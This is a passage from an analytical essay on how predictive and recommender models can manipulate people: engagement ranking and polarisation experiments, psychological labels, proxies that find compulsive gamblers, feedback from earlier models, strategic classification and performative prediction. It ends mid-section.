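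More recent studies avoid the problem by showing the advertisements to participants directly. In one experiment in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), people rated iPhone advertisements that an AI system had written for particular personalities. They found the advertisements more effective when these matched their own extraversion or openness. After seeing the extravert version, people said they would pay about $33 more for the phone for each standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) they scored higher in extraversion. The figure for openness was $19, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. These amounts were hypothetical, and people often say they would pay more than they actually would.

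*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) reports four studies, each with between 440 and 804 British participants, who rated how persuasive they found ten political advertisements. They rated the ones that matched their personality as more persuasive. The paper defends the use of ratings by citing a meta-analysis in which such ratings correlated at 0.41 with attitudes or intentions. That correlation accounts for only about 17% of the variation, so ratings are a poor basis for estimating how many votes a campaign would gain.

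A follow-up, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), again matched political advertisements to people's openness. The matched advertisements kept an advantage even when people knew about the targeting, which challenges the idea that manipulation depends on secrecy. Either the matched messages persuade for acceptable reasons, such as raising topics the reader cares about, or knowing about an influence protects people less than Susser and colleagues expect. Either way, a firm can't assume that telling people "we chose this for you" removes the effect.

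Matching a message to personality probably makes it somewhat more appealing, at least for openness and extraversion. How much it changes what people do is still unclear, because the studies that measured behaviour didn't control who saw what, and the better-controlled ones mostly measured opinions.

Some researchers have proposed predicting people's susceptibility to influence directly. *Susceptibility to social influence predicts behavior on Facebook* treats it as a trait in its own right, and suggests that campaigners who want to predict behaviour should look for signs of it in the traces people leave online. It notes that such predictions could support healthy habits but also invade people's privacy. A susceptibility score resembles an uplift score, but it describes how easily a person is influenced in general, so a firm could use it to choose targets for a message it has never tested.

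### Engagement as a label

Social media sites mostly predict engagement, which means clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement for each tweet, including whether a user would spend at least two minutes on it. The justification is that people's behavior reveals their preferences. By this reasoning, someone who keeps opening videos of road accidents wants more of them.

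The kind of engagement a model predicts also matters. In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would prioritise "meaningful social interactions". The change favoured posts likely to start conversations among friends and family over posts that people only read or watched. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents in which Facebook researchers warned that the change rewarded outrage, because angry posts attract many comments. Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of social division.

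Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether people want the content that an engagement label selects. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

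The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The algorithm's choices also contained more hostility towards the other political side, and readers felt worse about that side after reading them. Readers felt more of every emotion in the survey, including both happiness and anger. Milli and colleagues had expected them to feel happier but less angry, assuming that Twitter would want people to come back in a good mood.

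Participants valued the algorithm's tweets very slightly more than the recent ones overall (0.06 standard deviations), but valued its political tweets less (0.18 lower). Twitter's tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm on. So at least for politics, the behaviour Twitter's model predicted was a poor guide to what its users said they wanted. The audit shows that the ranking favours angry tweets, but because it compares two lists at a single moment, it gives little evidence about whether people who read them for months become angrier.

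Field experiments on this question have had mixed results. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues re-ranked the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer before a presidential election. Their browser extension used a language model to check each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as support for political violence. The extension moved posts with at least four of the eight down the feed in one experiment and up in the other, while control groups saw their usual feeds.

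After a week with fewer of these posts, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, while people who saw more of them felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first effect could be anywhere from near zero to four degrees. Anger and sadness changed while people were using the feed, but not in the survey at the end. About three quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so the feed changed how people felt about others without most of them being aware of it.

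Engagement did not change significantly in either experiment. Piccardi and colleagues also found that the hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, which is odd if hostile posts rank higher because the model predicts engagement. One possible explanation is that X had already selected every post in the comparison for its expected engagement, which would have left out the dull moderate ones. The researchers did find that political posts in general got more engagement than other posts.

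In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test, assigning 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings for six months around the 2024 election. Some alternatives favoured posts that showed curiosity or compassion, while others added news from reliable sources or posts that should appeal to both parties. Across all five, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, but on X it rose by 0.32, so replacing a platform's usual ranking doesn't always reduce the time people spend there.

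The effect on polarisation is small, and it only just passed the 5% significance level in a study with ten planned outcomes. If the rankings had no effect and the ten outcomes were independent, there would still have been a 40% chance of at least one such result. The effect is more believable because all five rankings shifted polarisation in the same direction and its size is similar to Piccardi and colleagues' result. There was no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. An alternative ranking is still a form of steering, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that got added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes.

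Earlier experiments with Meta, during the 2020 election, had found nothing comparable. Researchers replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, and people used the platforms less but kept the same political attitudes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, offer an explanation. In 2023 they paid 4,965 users of X to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, regardless of which they had used before. As in the Meta experiments, users who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed didn't change their political views, but those who switched the other way used X more and became more conservative on policy and current events. For example, 25% of them thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological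 feed.

The difference probably arose because people on the algorithmic feed started following conservative activists it showed them. Anyone who later turns the algorithm off still sees those accounts, so an experiment that only turns it off can miss an effect that happened years ago. The two groups may also have differed from the start, because people had to choose the chronological feed themselves and only 24% had. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on hostility between the parties in either direction. We also can't tell from their result how much of the shift came from predicting engagement, since X's owner can build other preferences into the ranking.

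This suggests that a label can keep affecting users after a developer replaces it. If a site trains its model on engagement for two years and then switches to a better label, its users will still have the follows and habits that the old label produced.

### Asking people what they want

The obvious alternative to predicting engagement is to ask people what they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each participant had judged and picking the ten that the person most wanted to see. These lists contained less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's. But most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents, along with attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. On reflection, many people apparently want to hear about politics from those who agree with them.

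This might partly be because there were so few tweets to choose from, and Twitter had already picked about half of them for engagement, so there may have been no polite tweets from the other side to show. Milli and colleagues also tried a small adjustment that broke ties between equally popular tweets in favor of the less hostile one. It greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more tweets from their own side. With this adjustment, the ranking no longer depends only on users' answers, because someone has to decide that hostility is bad.

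Another approach is to let people choose general values and rank posts by those. In an experiment in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 participants saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, one in Twitter's order and one ranked by a particular value, and had to say which was which. This is worth testing before offering people the choice, because a setting called "tradition" or "achievement" gives them no control if they can't see what it does. The posts still came from Twitter's engagement feed, so users could reorder them but couldn't get anything that feed had left out.

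*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young American adults to put together news feeds for imaginary people with particular values. It concludes that ranking by stated preferences could usefully complement ranking by engagement, but it describes how to collect those preferences as an open question. Designing a feed takes much more effort than clicking, and people may choose worthier news for an imaginary person than they would read themselves.

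The main drawback of all these labels is that they are scarce. A site records whether each visitor clicked on each post, but most people never fill in a survey, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Developers can train a second model to predict the missing answers, but its mistakes then affect the ranking. For a shop, a rating a month after the purchase would be a better measure of satisfaction than the sale itself, but the shop has to wait for it and can influence it, as taxi drivers do when they ask passengers for five stars. A practical compromise is to train mostly on the plentiful label and check the results against considered answers, so that developers notice when clicks go up but satisfaction doesn't.

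### Should mental characteristics be off limits?

Pfau and Jung take a stricter approach. They worry that personalised recommendations can encourage addictive use or manipulate the emotions of large groups. To limit this, they say developers must not use a person's mental and psychological characteristics as the label. They also rule out loss functions that can train predictors of such characteristics.

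The first half of the rule would stop the gym from predicting low mood and would forbid scores for extraversion or susceptibility. This protects people in a way that good intentions at the start of a project can't. If a firm never creates a list of its most anxious customers, a new manager can't use it to sell them something and a hacker can't steal it.

The second half doesn't work as written. Squared error can train a model to predict anxiety as easily as shopping, and so can most other common loss functions. Banning every loss that could do this would leave developers with almost none to use. Pfau and Jung presumably mean that nobody should combine a loss with a psychological label, but then the second half adds little to the first.

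Even the first half misses a lot. Suppose the gym stops predicting mood and instead predicts whether a member signs a twelve-month contract. If members sign more readily after sleeping badly, and the model has their sleep data, it can learn to pick the same people at the same moments without a mood column. The next section covers how ordinary features can reveal this kind of vulnerability. An uplift label raises another problem, because it is unclear whether being easily persuaded by a certain email counts as a psychological characteristic. If it does, a tendency to click probably does too, and the rule would ban most recommender systems. If it doesn't, a firm can rank people by how easily it can influence them and still comply.

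The rule would also forbid some useful models. A car that warns a drowsy driver relies on an estimate of her mental state. A crisis helpline might want to predict which callers are in immediate danger of suicide so it can answer them first, and a clinic might screen patients for depression. The rule might also exclude survey labels, since "Do you want to see posts like this?" is a question about the user's mental state. It can even conflict with one of Pfau and Jung's own proposals, which is to add a penalty to the loss so that predictions about a person stay the same across different mental states. Developers need to know those states during training to calculate the penalty, and if users haven't reported them, someone has to build the kind of predictor that the rule prohibits.

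It makes more sense to judge a label together with the action it leads to. The drowsiness model only warns the driver, who can see why the warning came and almost certainly wants it. A developer could reasonably use a mental characteristic as a label under similar conditions if the organisation writes down the permitted action in advance and blocks every other use of the score.

Gambling is a harder case. To limit the deposits of customers who are losing control, a betting firm needs to know who they are, and banning the label would leave it unable to find them. But the same customers may also spend the most after a free bet, which gives the marketing department a reason to ask for the scores. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence that the firm uses the score to protect people, such as a record of whose deposits it limited and whether any of those customers received a free bet the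 same week. If the firm can't produce that, Pfau and Jung's ban is the safer option, even though some customers will go without help.

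## Choosing the training data and features

A betting firm could follow Pfau and Jung's rule against psychological labels and still build a model that finds vulnerable people. Suppose its marketing model predicts whether a customer will bet her own money within a day of getting a free bet. The features are the hour of each visit, visits per week and seconds between bets. These features can act as proxies for compulsive gambling, even though no column records it.

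### How a sales model finds vulnerable customers

Let $v$ be 1 for a customer who gambles compulsively and 0 for anyone else. Suppose compulsive gamblers respond to a free bet with probability $p_1$ and other customers with probability $p_0$, and that hour, frequency and speed matter only because of what they reveal about $v$. The most accurate score for a customer with features $\mathbf{x}$ is then

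$$P(y = 1 \mid \mathbf{x}) = p_0 + (p_1 - p_0)\,P(v = 1 \mid \mathbf{x})$$

If $p_1$ is larger than $p_0$, ranking customers by this score is the same as ranking them by their probability of gambling compulsively. The formula also works if $v$ stands for debt or distress, as long as people in that state respond more often and the features help predict that state.

In an invented example, 1,000 of a firm's 10,000 customers gamble compulsively. Of these, 60% bet late at night, on most days and within seconds of their last bet, while only 5% of the other customers do all three. The pattern fits 600 compulsive gamblers and 450 other people. With $p_1 = 0.5$ and $p_0 = 0.1$, the model gives these 1,050 customers a score of 0.33 and everyone else 0.12. If the firm sends free bets to the high scorers, 57% of the recipients gamble compulsively, compared with 10% if it picks customers at random.

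Suppose the firm had recorded $v$, perhaps from a questionnaire, and deletes the column to protect people. With the column, it could have sent a free bet to all 1,000 compulsive gamblers. It still reaches 600 of them after the deletion, whereas 1,050 random offers would have reached about 105. Deleting the column therefore helps, but most of the problem remains. Deleting the hour of each visit as well might achieve little, because someone who bets every few seconds on most days probably also bets at night.

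Deleting sensitive information also prevents the firm from counting how many vulnerable people get its offers. It is better to keep the information out of the marketing model but collect it from a small sample of customers who agree to a confidential survey. An auditor can then compare the share of compulsive gamblers in the whole sample with their share among those who got offers. She can also try to predict the survey answers from the model's features, to see how much those features reveal.

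Proxies can be powerful, but they may also reveal little about a person. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tried to predict the income and intelligence of about 1,550 Kenyans from twelve facts about their phone use, such as how many calls they made and texts they received. These facts explained only about 2% of the variation in either trait. Simpler rules with three features, tested on people left out of training, explained 1.8% of the variation in income and 0.4% in intelligence. Even in the invented example, 43% of the customers who fit the pattern don't gamble compulsively, and some may be nurses who have just finished a night shift.

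### Real cases

The best-known real case is that of the American retailer Target. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes how Target's model recognised pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products, so that the company could advertise baby products to them. A father complained that his teenage daughter was getting these advertisements, and later found out that she was pregnant. The paper cites two press reports from February 2012. If the reports are right, the model was correct about one customer, but we can't tell from the story how often it was wrong or whether the advertisements changed what anyone bought.

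The Target case is better evidence that firms can infer private facts than that they exploit vulnerable people, because pregnancy isn't a weakness in someone's judgement. Pistilli and Trevelin use the case to argue that a shopper who agrees to share her purchases hasn't given informed consent to reveal a pregnancy, since she can't foresee what a company might work out from them.

The internal Facebook documents about stressed or insecure teenagers are more relevant to vulnerability. They are evidence that the company offered or discussed an ability to detect such moods, but not that it used this ability to target advertisements. Pfau and Jung cite a third case, the British firm Cambridge Analytica, which obtained Facebook users' data without permission and built psychological profiles for political advertising. The misuse of the data is well established, but whether the profiles changed anyone's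 vote is much less clear, and Pfau and Jung offer no measurement of this.

None of these cases proves that a firm inferred a vulnerability, targeted people because of it and changed their behaviour, partly because outsiders rarely see all three. A firm's records might show who got an offer but not why the model picked them, and the firm itself may never have checked. European law limits how firms may exploit vulnerability, whether or not they intend to.

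### Data that an earlier model has shaped

Accurate records of what people did can still mislead a developer if an earlier system prompted the behavior. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, write $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ for the distribution of data that arises while a model $\phi$ is in use. A firm that trains a new model on records collected under an old model $\phi$ fits the new one to $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$, which describes how people behaved under that old model.

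Suppose a shop's old system sent a discount to 95% of the people who visited at night and 5% of those who visited by day. The shop has records of 1,000 visitors of each kind.

| | Night | Day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought after getting a discount | 190 of 950 | 2 of 50 | 192 of 1,000 |
| Bought without a discount | 5 of 50 | 19 of 950 | 24 of 1,000 |

Overall, 19.5% of night visitors bought something, compared with 2.1% of daytime visitors. A new propensity model would learn that night visitors are about nine times as likely to buy. But without discounts the rates are 10% and 2%, so night visitors are really only five times as likely to buy. If the shop uses the new scores to decide who gets a discount, night visitors will get even more discounts.

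The table also makes discounts look more effective than they are. People who got a discount bought 19.2% of the time, compared with 2.4% for people who didn't get one. Most of this 16.8-percentage-point gap exists because the old system sent discounts to people who were more likely to buy anyway.

The shop can correct for this because it sent some discounts to both groups at random and knows the probabilities. Let $a$ be 1 if a visitor got a discount and 0 if not, and let $\pi(\mathbf{x})$ be the probability that the old system would send her one. The purchase rate if everyone got a discount is roughly

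$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m}\frac{a^{(r)}\,y^{(r)}}{\pi(\mathbf{x}^{(r)})}$$

Each daytime buyer with a discount counts as 20 people, because the system gave discounts to one daytime visitor in 20. The weighted number of buyers is $190/0.95 + 2/0.05 = 240$, which is 12% of the 2,000 visitors. The same calculation for people without discounts, using $1 - \pi(\mathbf{x})$, gives 6%. The discount therefore raises the purchase rate by 6 percentage points on average, about a third of the estimate from the simple comparison.

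This only works if the system chooses some actions at random. If it had sent a discount to every night visitor and to nobody during the day, no calculation could separate the effect of the discount from the effect of the hour. Developers therefore let a system choose at random for a small share of people, which they call exploration. They also log the model version, the score, the action and its probability. The estimates can still be noisy. For example, the table's figure for daytime discounts depends on two buyers.

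Exploration can harm people if the action being tried is harmful. A betting firm shouldn't send free bets to random customers to learn their effect, because some of those customers will be compulsive gamblers. It could instead withhold a random share of the free bets it already planned to send, which would show how much those bets change behaviour without exposing anyone new.

Earlier decisions to help people can also hide their risk in the training data. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that the historical data behind many public systems record past decisions as well as outcomes. One of their examples is a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University, which raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. If students would graduate 60% of the time without advice and 67%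 of the time with it, a model trained on the advised students will learn the 67% rate. If the university then decides these students are safe and stops advising them, their graduation rate will fall back to 60%.

Random choices made today can't undo habits people formed years ago, such as following the accounts X's algorithm showed them. A developer can reduce this problem by using data from new customers, though new customers may differ from existing ones in other ways.

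### Does fair representation prevent manipulation?

Pfau and Jung advise developers to represent different groups fairly in the training data. Their reason, that biased data can shut people out of a system's benefits, is a good one. But they also call fair representation "instrumental for avoiding the manipulation of individuals" without offering evidence.

Representative training data reduces some errors. If only 2% of a bank's past borrowers were over 70, a model that minimises average loss can score older people inaccurately with little effect on that average. Some of them will then pay too much or get no loan. Models can also do poorly in a new setting. Liu and colleagues report that a widely used model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed 67% of cases in checks at other hospitals, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Better data from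 those hospitals might have helped, though unrepresentative data isn't the only possible cause.

Errors can limit people's freedom as well. If a job site has few records of women in engineering, it may rarely show engineering jobs to women, who then have fewer options. A defender of Pfau and Jung could say they mean this kind of undue influence.

But fixing the errors can make manipulation more effective. Suppose older compulsive gamblers bet slowly and on weekday mornings, so the late-night pattern doesn't fit them. The betting firm's model has too few older customers in its data to learn this, so it gives most of them an average score. The firm then follows Pfau and Jung's advice and adds several thousand older customers to the data. The new model is more accurate for older people and fairer by most statistical measures, but the firm also uses it to send free bets to those least able to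 resist.

Under-representation had protected those customers by accident. This suggests asking what happens to people once the model identifies them. Patients identified as having sepsis get treatment, so a sepsis model should work equally well for every group. But if a model identifies compulsive gamblers and sends them free bets, better representation spreads the harm more evenly. Fair representation is still a good rule for systems that give people something they want, but developers can't use it to determine whether a system does that.

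### Features that people can change

Research on strategic classification covers people who, unlike those discussed so far, know what the model looks for. The usual assumption is that they will change a feature if they gain more than they lose by doing so.

People commonly change their behavior to improve their credit scores. Björkegren and colleagues found more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score". They also cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which getting a larger loan was one of the top five reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts. Saving may benefit these people, so it would be odd to call it cheating just because they did it to get a larger loan.

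*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) distinguishes effort that improves what an evaluator cares about from effort that only improves the features. For example, a student can raise a test mark by studying or by cheating. The paper examines when a scoring rule can get people to choose the effort that the evaluator wants.

Suppose a credit score gives an applicant 10 points for opening a store card, which takes 1 unit of effort, and 25 points for repaying a debt, which takes 3. Opening cards gives more points per unit of effort, so with 3 units to spend, she gets 30 points from three cards and only 25 from repaying the debt. If she cares only about her score, she will open the cards, even though this may make her more likely to get into trouble. The lender could make repayment the better choice by giving it more than 30 points. It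 could also count only the first card, in which case she would open one and spend the rest of her effort on the debt.

Changing the points for a feature only helps if the lender can tell repaying debt apart from opening a new card. Many credit scores depend on the share of available credit that a borrower is using. Repaying debt lowers this share, but so does opening a card, because it raises her total limit. Suppose this share is the lender's only feature, and one unit of effort improves it by 10 when spent on opening cards and by 8.3 when spent on repayment. Giving the feature more weight makes both actions more valuable to her, but opening cards still raises her score more for the same effort.

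Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem covers cases like this. Let $\alpha_{ki}$ be the amount that one unit of effort on action $k$ contributes to feature $i$. To test whether a rule can induce a particular action $j$, find the least effort that would improve every feature at least as much as one unit of $j$ does:

$$\kappa_j = \min_{\mathbf{u} \ge 0} \sum_k u_k \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_k \alpha_{ki} u_k \ge \alpha_{ji} \text{ for every feature } i$$

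Here $u_k$ is the effort spent on action $k$. $\kappa_j$ is never more than 1, because one unit of $j$ can always replace itself. If $\kappa_j$ is below 1, people can get the same features with less effort by doing something else, so no rule that rewards higher features will make them choose $j$. If $\kappa_j$ equals 1, putting all their effort into $j$ is a best response to some weighted sum of the features.

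For the single feature above, 0.83 units of effort on cards replace 1 unit of repayment, so $\kappa$ is 0.83 and the lender can't induce repayment. If the lender adds total debt as a second feature, cards can no longer replace repayment, because opening a card doesn't reduce what the applicant owes. Then $\kappa$ is 1, and the lender can find weights that make repayment worthwhile.

An action can pass this test even if it is not the quickest way to improve any single feature. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, a unit of studying adds 2 to a student's test result and 2 to her homework. A unit of cheating adds 3 to the test only, and a unit of copying adds 3 to the homework only. To get the same marks without studying, she needs two thirds of a unit of each, or 1.33 units. A teacher who weights the two marks suitably can therefore get her to study. If cheating and copying each added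 5, she would need only 0.8 units, and no grading scheme would get her to study.

The theorem assumes that people respond perfectly, that they always want a higher score, and that the evaluator knows how effort affects each feature. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) instead studies people who only want a good chance of passing a cutoff and may not fully understand the rule. Suppose the lender raises the reward for repayment to 40 points, but the applicant is only 10 points short of the cutoff and has to repay the debt in one go. She will still open the store card, because it gets her the loan for 1 unit of effort instead of 3.

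The evaluator's aims may also be bad. The same mathematics would help a casino design a loyalty scheme that gets people to gamble more. Hardt and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a video platform rewards creators for consistency because this makes their audiences easier to predict. A feature can also do harm by accident. Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss Virginia Eubanks's argument about a child-welfare system that counts a family's past use of food stamps and public housing when it estimates risk. Families who know this may avoid asking for help they need.

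### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

The Kenyan study tested whether developers can allow for such responses in advance. Digital lenders in Kenya already used phone records to set loan limits, and by a 2018 estimate, 27% of adults had an outstanding digital loan. Financial regulations prevented Björkegren and colleagues from lending money themselves, so they built an app that collected similar data and paid people according to how a model classified them. The app ran for about 16 weeks on the phones of 1,557 participants around Nairobi.

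In some weeks the app paid nothing, so that the researchers could see how people normally used their phones. In other weeks, it paid a randomly chosen amount for one kind of behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. The responses showed how hard each behaviour was to change. Outgoing texts were easy to change, and phone calls were much harder. In the last stage, people could earn up to 1,000 shillings (roughly $10) if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income.

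The researchers modelled the cost of changing a behaviour as rising with the square of the change. If a rule pays $\beta$ cents for each extra action and the estimated cost parameter is $\alpha$, a typical person changes her behaviour by about $\beta/\alpha$. The standard rule for detecting high earners deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. With a cost parameter of 0.035, the model predicts that people would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The rule also paid 0.625 cents per outgoing call, but the cost parameter for calls was 0.591, so the predicted increase was only about one call.

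A standard linear rule minimises its error on people's ordinary behaviour. The robust version minimises its error on the behaviour it expects after people have responded:

$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\boldsymbol{\beta}} \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[y_i - \beta_0 - \boldsymbol{\beta}^\top\big(\mathbf{x}_i + C_i^{-1}\boldsymbol{\beta}\big)\Big]^2$$

Here $C_i$ contains person $i$'s costs, and $C_i^{-1}\boldsymbol{\beta}$ is how far she will shift each feature. For income, this cut the deduction for outgoing texts from 0.395 to 0.107 cents but left the payment for calls almost unchanged.

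The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two rules and either kept it secret or showed them the formula and a calculator. They measured error in dollars, as the typical gap between what the rule paid someone and what it should have paid. These are the results for three targets combined (income, intelligence and phone activity):

| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $4.00 | $4.93 |
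| Robust rule | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule had only 8% more error than the secret standard rule, so a lender that wants to explain its decisions might not have to give up much accuracy. When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule's error was 13% lower. For income alone the advantage was smaller, with an error of $3.66 for the robust rule and $3.87 for the standard rule.

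There are reasons for caution about the results with disclosed rules, which come from 252 weeks of individual behaviour under the standard rule and 216 under the robust one. People who saw the income formula sent about 16 fewer texts and made about 12 more calls than in ordinary weeks. Both changes were in the direction the formula rewarded, but either could easily be due to chance. The average payment was only about $3 and both rules had errors of $4 or more, so neither predicted well. Because the phone data predicted so little, part of the robust rule's advantage may come from giving every feature less weight, as Björkegren and colleagues suggest for the results with secret rules.

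The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) revises the cost parameter for outgoing calls from 0.591 to 0.48, but texts are still far easier to change. It also tests whether developers could skip the experiment and instead ask people how they would respond. The model predicts that a rule using the survey answers would achieve about four fifths of the improvement provided by the parameters measured in the experiment when predicting income, but none of it when predicting intelligence. The researchers did not try the survey-based rules on participants.

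The appendix also extends the method to cases where people have already adapted to an old rule. A developer estimates how much each person has changed their behaviour and subtracts that change. This extension needs random variation in the incentives, and it depends more heavily on correctly modelling how hard it is for people to change their behaviour.

Accuracy doesn't measure the burden a rule places on the people it scores. If everyone can cut back on texting equally easily, they all send 11 fewer texts, the ranking stays the same and the lender notices nothing. But thousands of people have not sent messages they wanted to send. Björkegren and colleagues include an optional term in their formula that counts people's effort against a rule, though a firm that cares only about profit has little reason to use it. People also differ in how easily they can adapt. Someone at the 90th percentile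 found it 2.5 times easier than someone at the 10th, so a rule that people can game will tend to favour those with more skill or spare time.

Using only features that people can't change, such as age or birthplace, prevents gaming, but it also means that nothing people do can improve their scores. Keeping the scoring rule secret has similar drawbacks, because insiders learn it anyway and everyone else has to guess. A feature that people can improve through worthwhile effort is often better than one they can't change, even if it predicts slightly less well.

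### Deciding whether to keep a feature

Developers can put each feature through the following checks:

1. Write down what the score will trigger, and whether a vulnerable person is better or worse off if the model finds her.
2. Train the model with and without the feature. If the error on new cases hardly changes, drop it. Test closely related features as a group, since one can stand in for another.
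3. Using a sample of people who have agreed to answer sensitive questions, check whether the feature increases the share of vulnerable people who get the action. If it does and the action could harm them, drop the feature or exclude those people from the action.
4. Look up what earlier systems did to the behaviour that the feature records. If they influenced it, use data from random choices where possible, and weight it by the logged probabilities.
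5. Check how well the model works for each group. Add data for groups that it serves badly if a good score benefits them, but repeat the third check afterwards.
6. Ask what people would do to improve the feature, what it would cost them, and whether that would be good for them. Drop any feature that rewards giving up something they need, such as food aid.
7. Look for a cheaper action that improves the same features. If there is one, add a feature that tells the two apart, or reduce the weight.

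The checks can conflict. Time spent on a gambling-help page might be the best sign that someone needs protection, but customers may stop reading the page if they learn that the firm uses it to restrict their accounts. The firm could use the visits only to offer help, or leave them out of the model and accept that it will miss some people who need protection. It should ask customers before choosing, because the better option depends on how they would react.

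For the free-bet model, the firm should test removing hour, frequency and speed together. If that cuts the share of compulsive gamblers among the recipients from 57% to about 10%, the firm should leave all three out, even though fewer people will respond to the offers. The team that sets deposit limits can keep using these features, provided the marketing team can't see the resulting scores.

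## Checking whether the loss function rewards steering

A developer who has chosen a harmless label and dropped the risky features still has to decide what counts as a good prediction. Learning what people do is the only way to reduce the average loss unless they react to their scores. In that case, the loss also falls when they become easier to predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe as a second way to be good at prediction. The developer therefore needs to check whether her way of training and choosing models rewards making people more predictable.

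### A forecast that changes its own outcome

Suppose the gym's app tells new members how likely they are to still be coming in three months. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model has no features that tell new members apart, so everyone sees the same forecast $p$. A gloomy forecast puts people off and a cheerful one encourages them, so the share who stay is

$$q(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p$$

In this invented example, the app shows members a forecast $p$ of their chance of staying, and the share who stay is $0.2 + 0.6p$. A fifth stay if the forecast is 0, and four fifths stay if it is 1. The only forecast that comes true is 0.5, the solution to $p = 0.2 + 0.6p$.

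Let $y$ be 1 for a member who stays and 0 for one who leaves. The expected squared error is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = 0.2 + 0.2\,p(1-p)$$

The error is 0.20 at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$ and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, the only forecast that matches the probability it produces.

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected squared error into two parts, which explains the odd result:

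$$\underbrace{q(1-q)}_{\text{variance of the outcome}} + \underbrace{(q-p)^2}_{\text{squared gap}}$$

The variance is the error that would remain even if the forecaster knew $q$ exactly. The gap is the distance between the forecast and $q$.

| Forecast shown | Share who stay | Variance | Squared gap | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.228 | 0.010 | 0.238 |
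| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.218 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.040 | 0.200 |

Telling members they have no chance of staying is wrong by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the error. But it also drives most of them away, and a group in which nearly everyone leaves is easier to predict than one that splits evenly, which lowers the error by 0.09. Telling them they are certain to stay gives the same error, so squared error gives the gym no reason to prefer either forecast, even though four times as many members keep coming under the second. If the gym picked 0 for its low error, it would be planting a false belief to improve its own statistics, which would count as manipulation under several of the accounts discussed earlier.

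### Separating learning from steering

To check a real model, a developer needs to separate these two sources of accuracy. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's settings and $h_\theta$ for the rule they produce. The previous section wrote $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ for the data that arise while model $\phi$ is in use. Researchers call $\mathcal{D}$, the function that assigns each model its data, the distribution map. For the gym, it turns a forecast $p$ into a population in which a share $0.2 + 0.6p$ stay. The performative risk is a model's expected loss on the data that its own use produces:

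$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(\mathbf{x},y)\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\; L\big((\mathbf{x},y), h_\theta\big)$$

The settings $\theta$ appear twice, because they determine both the predictions and the behaviour that the firm compares them with. Write $R(\phi, \theta)$ for the loss of model $\theta$ on data that arise under model $\phi$. Hardt and colleagues then split the performative risk:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{R(\phi,\theta)}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{R(\theta,\theta) - R(\phi,\theta)}_{\text{steering}}$$

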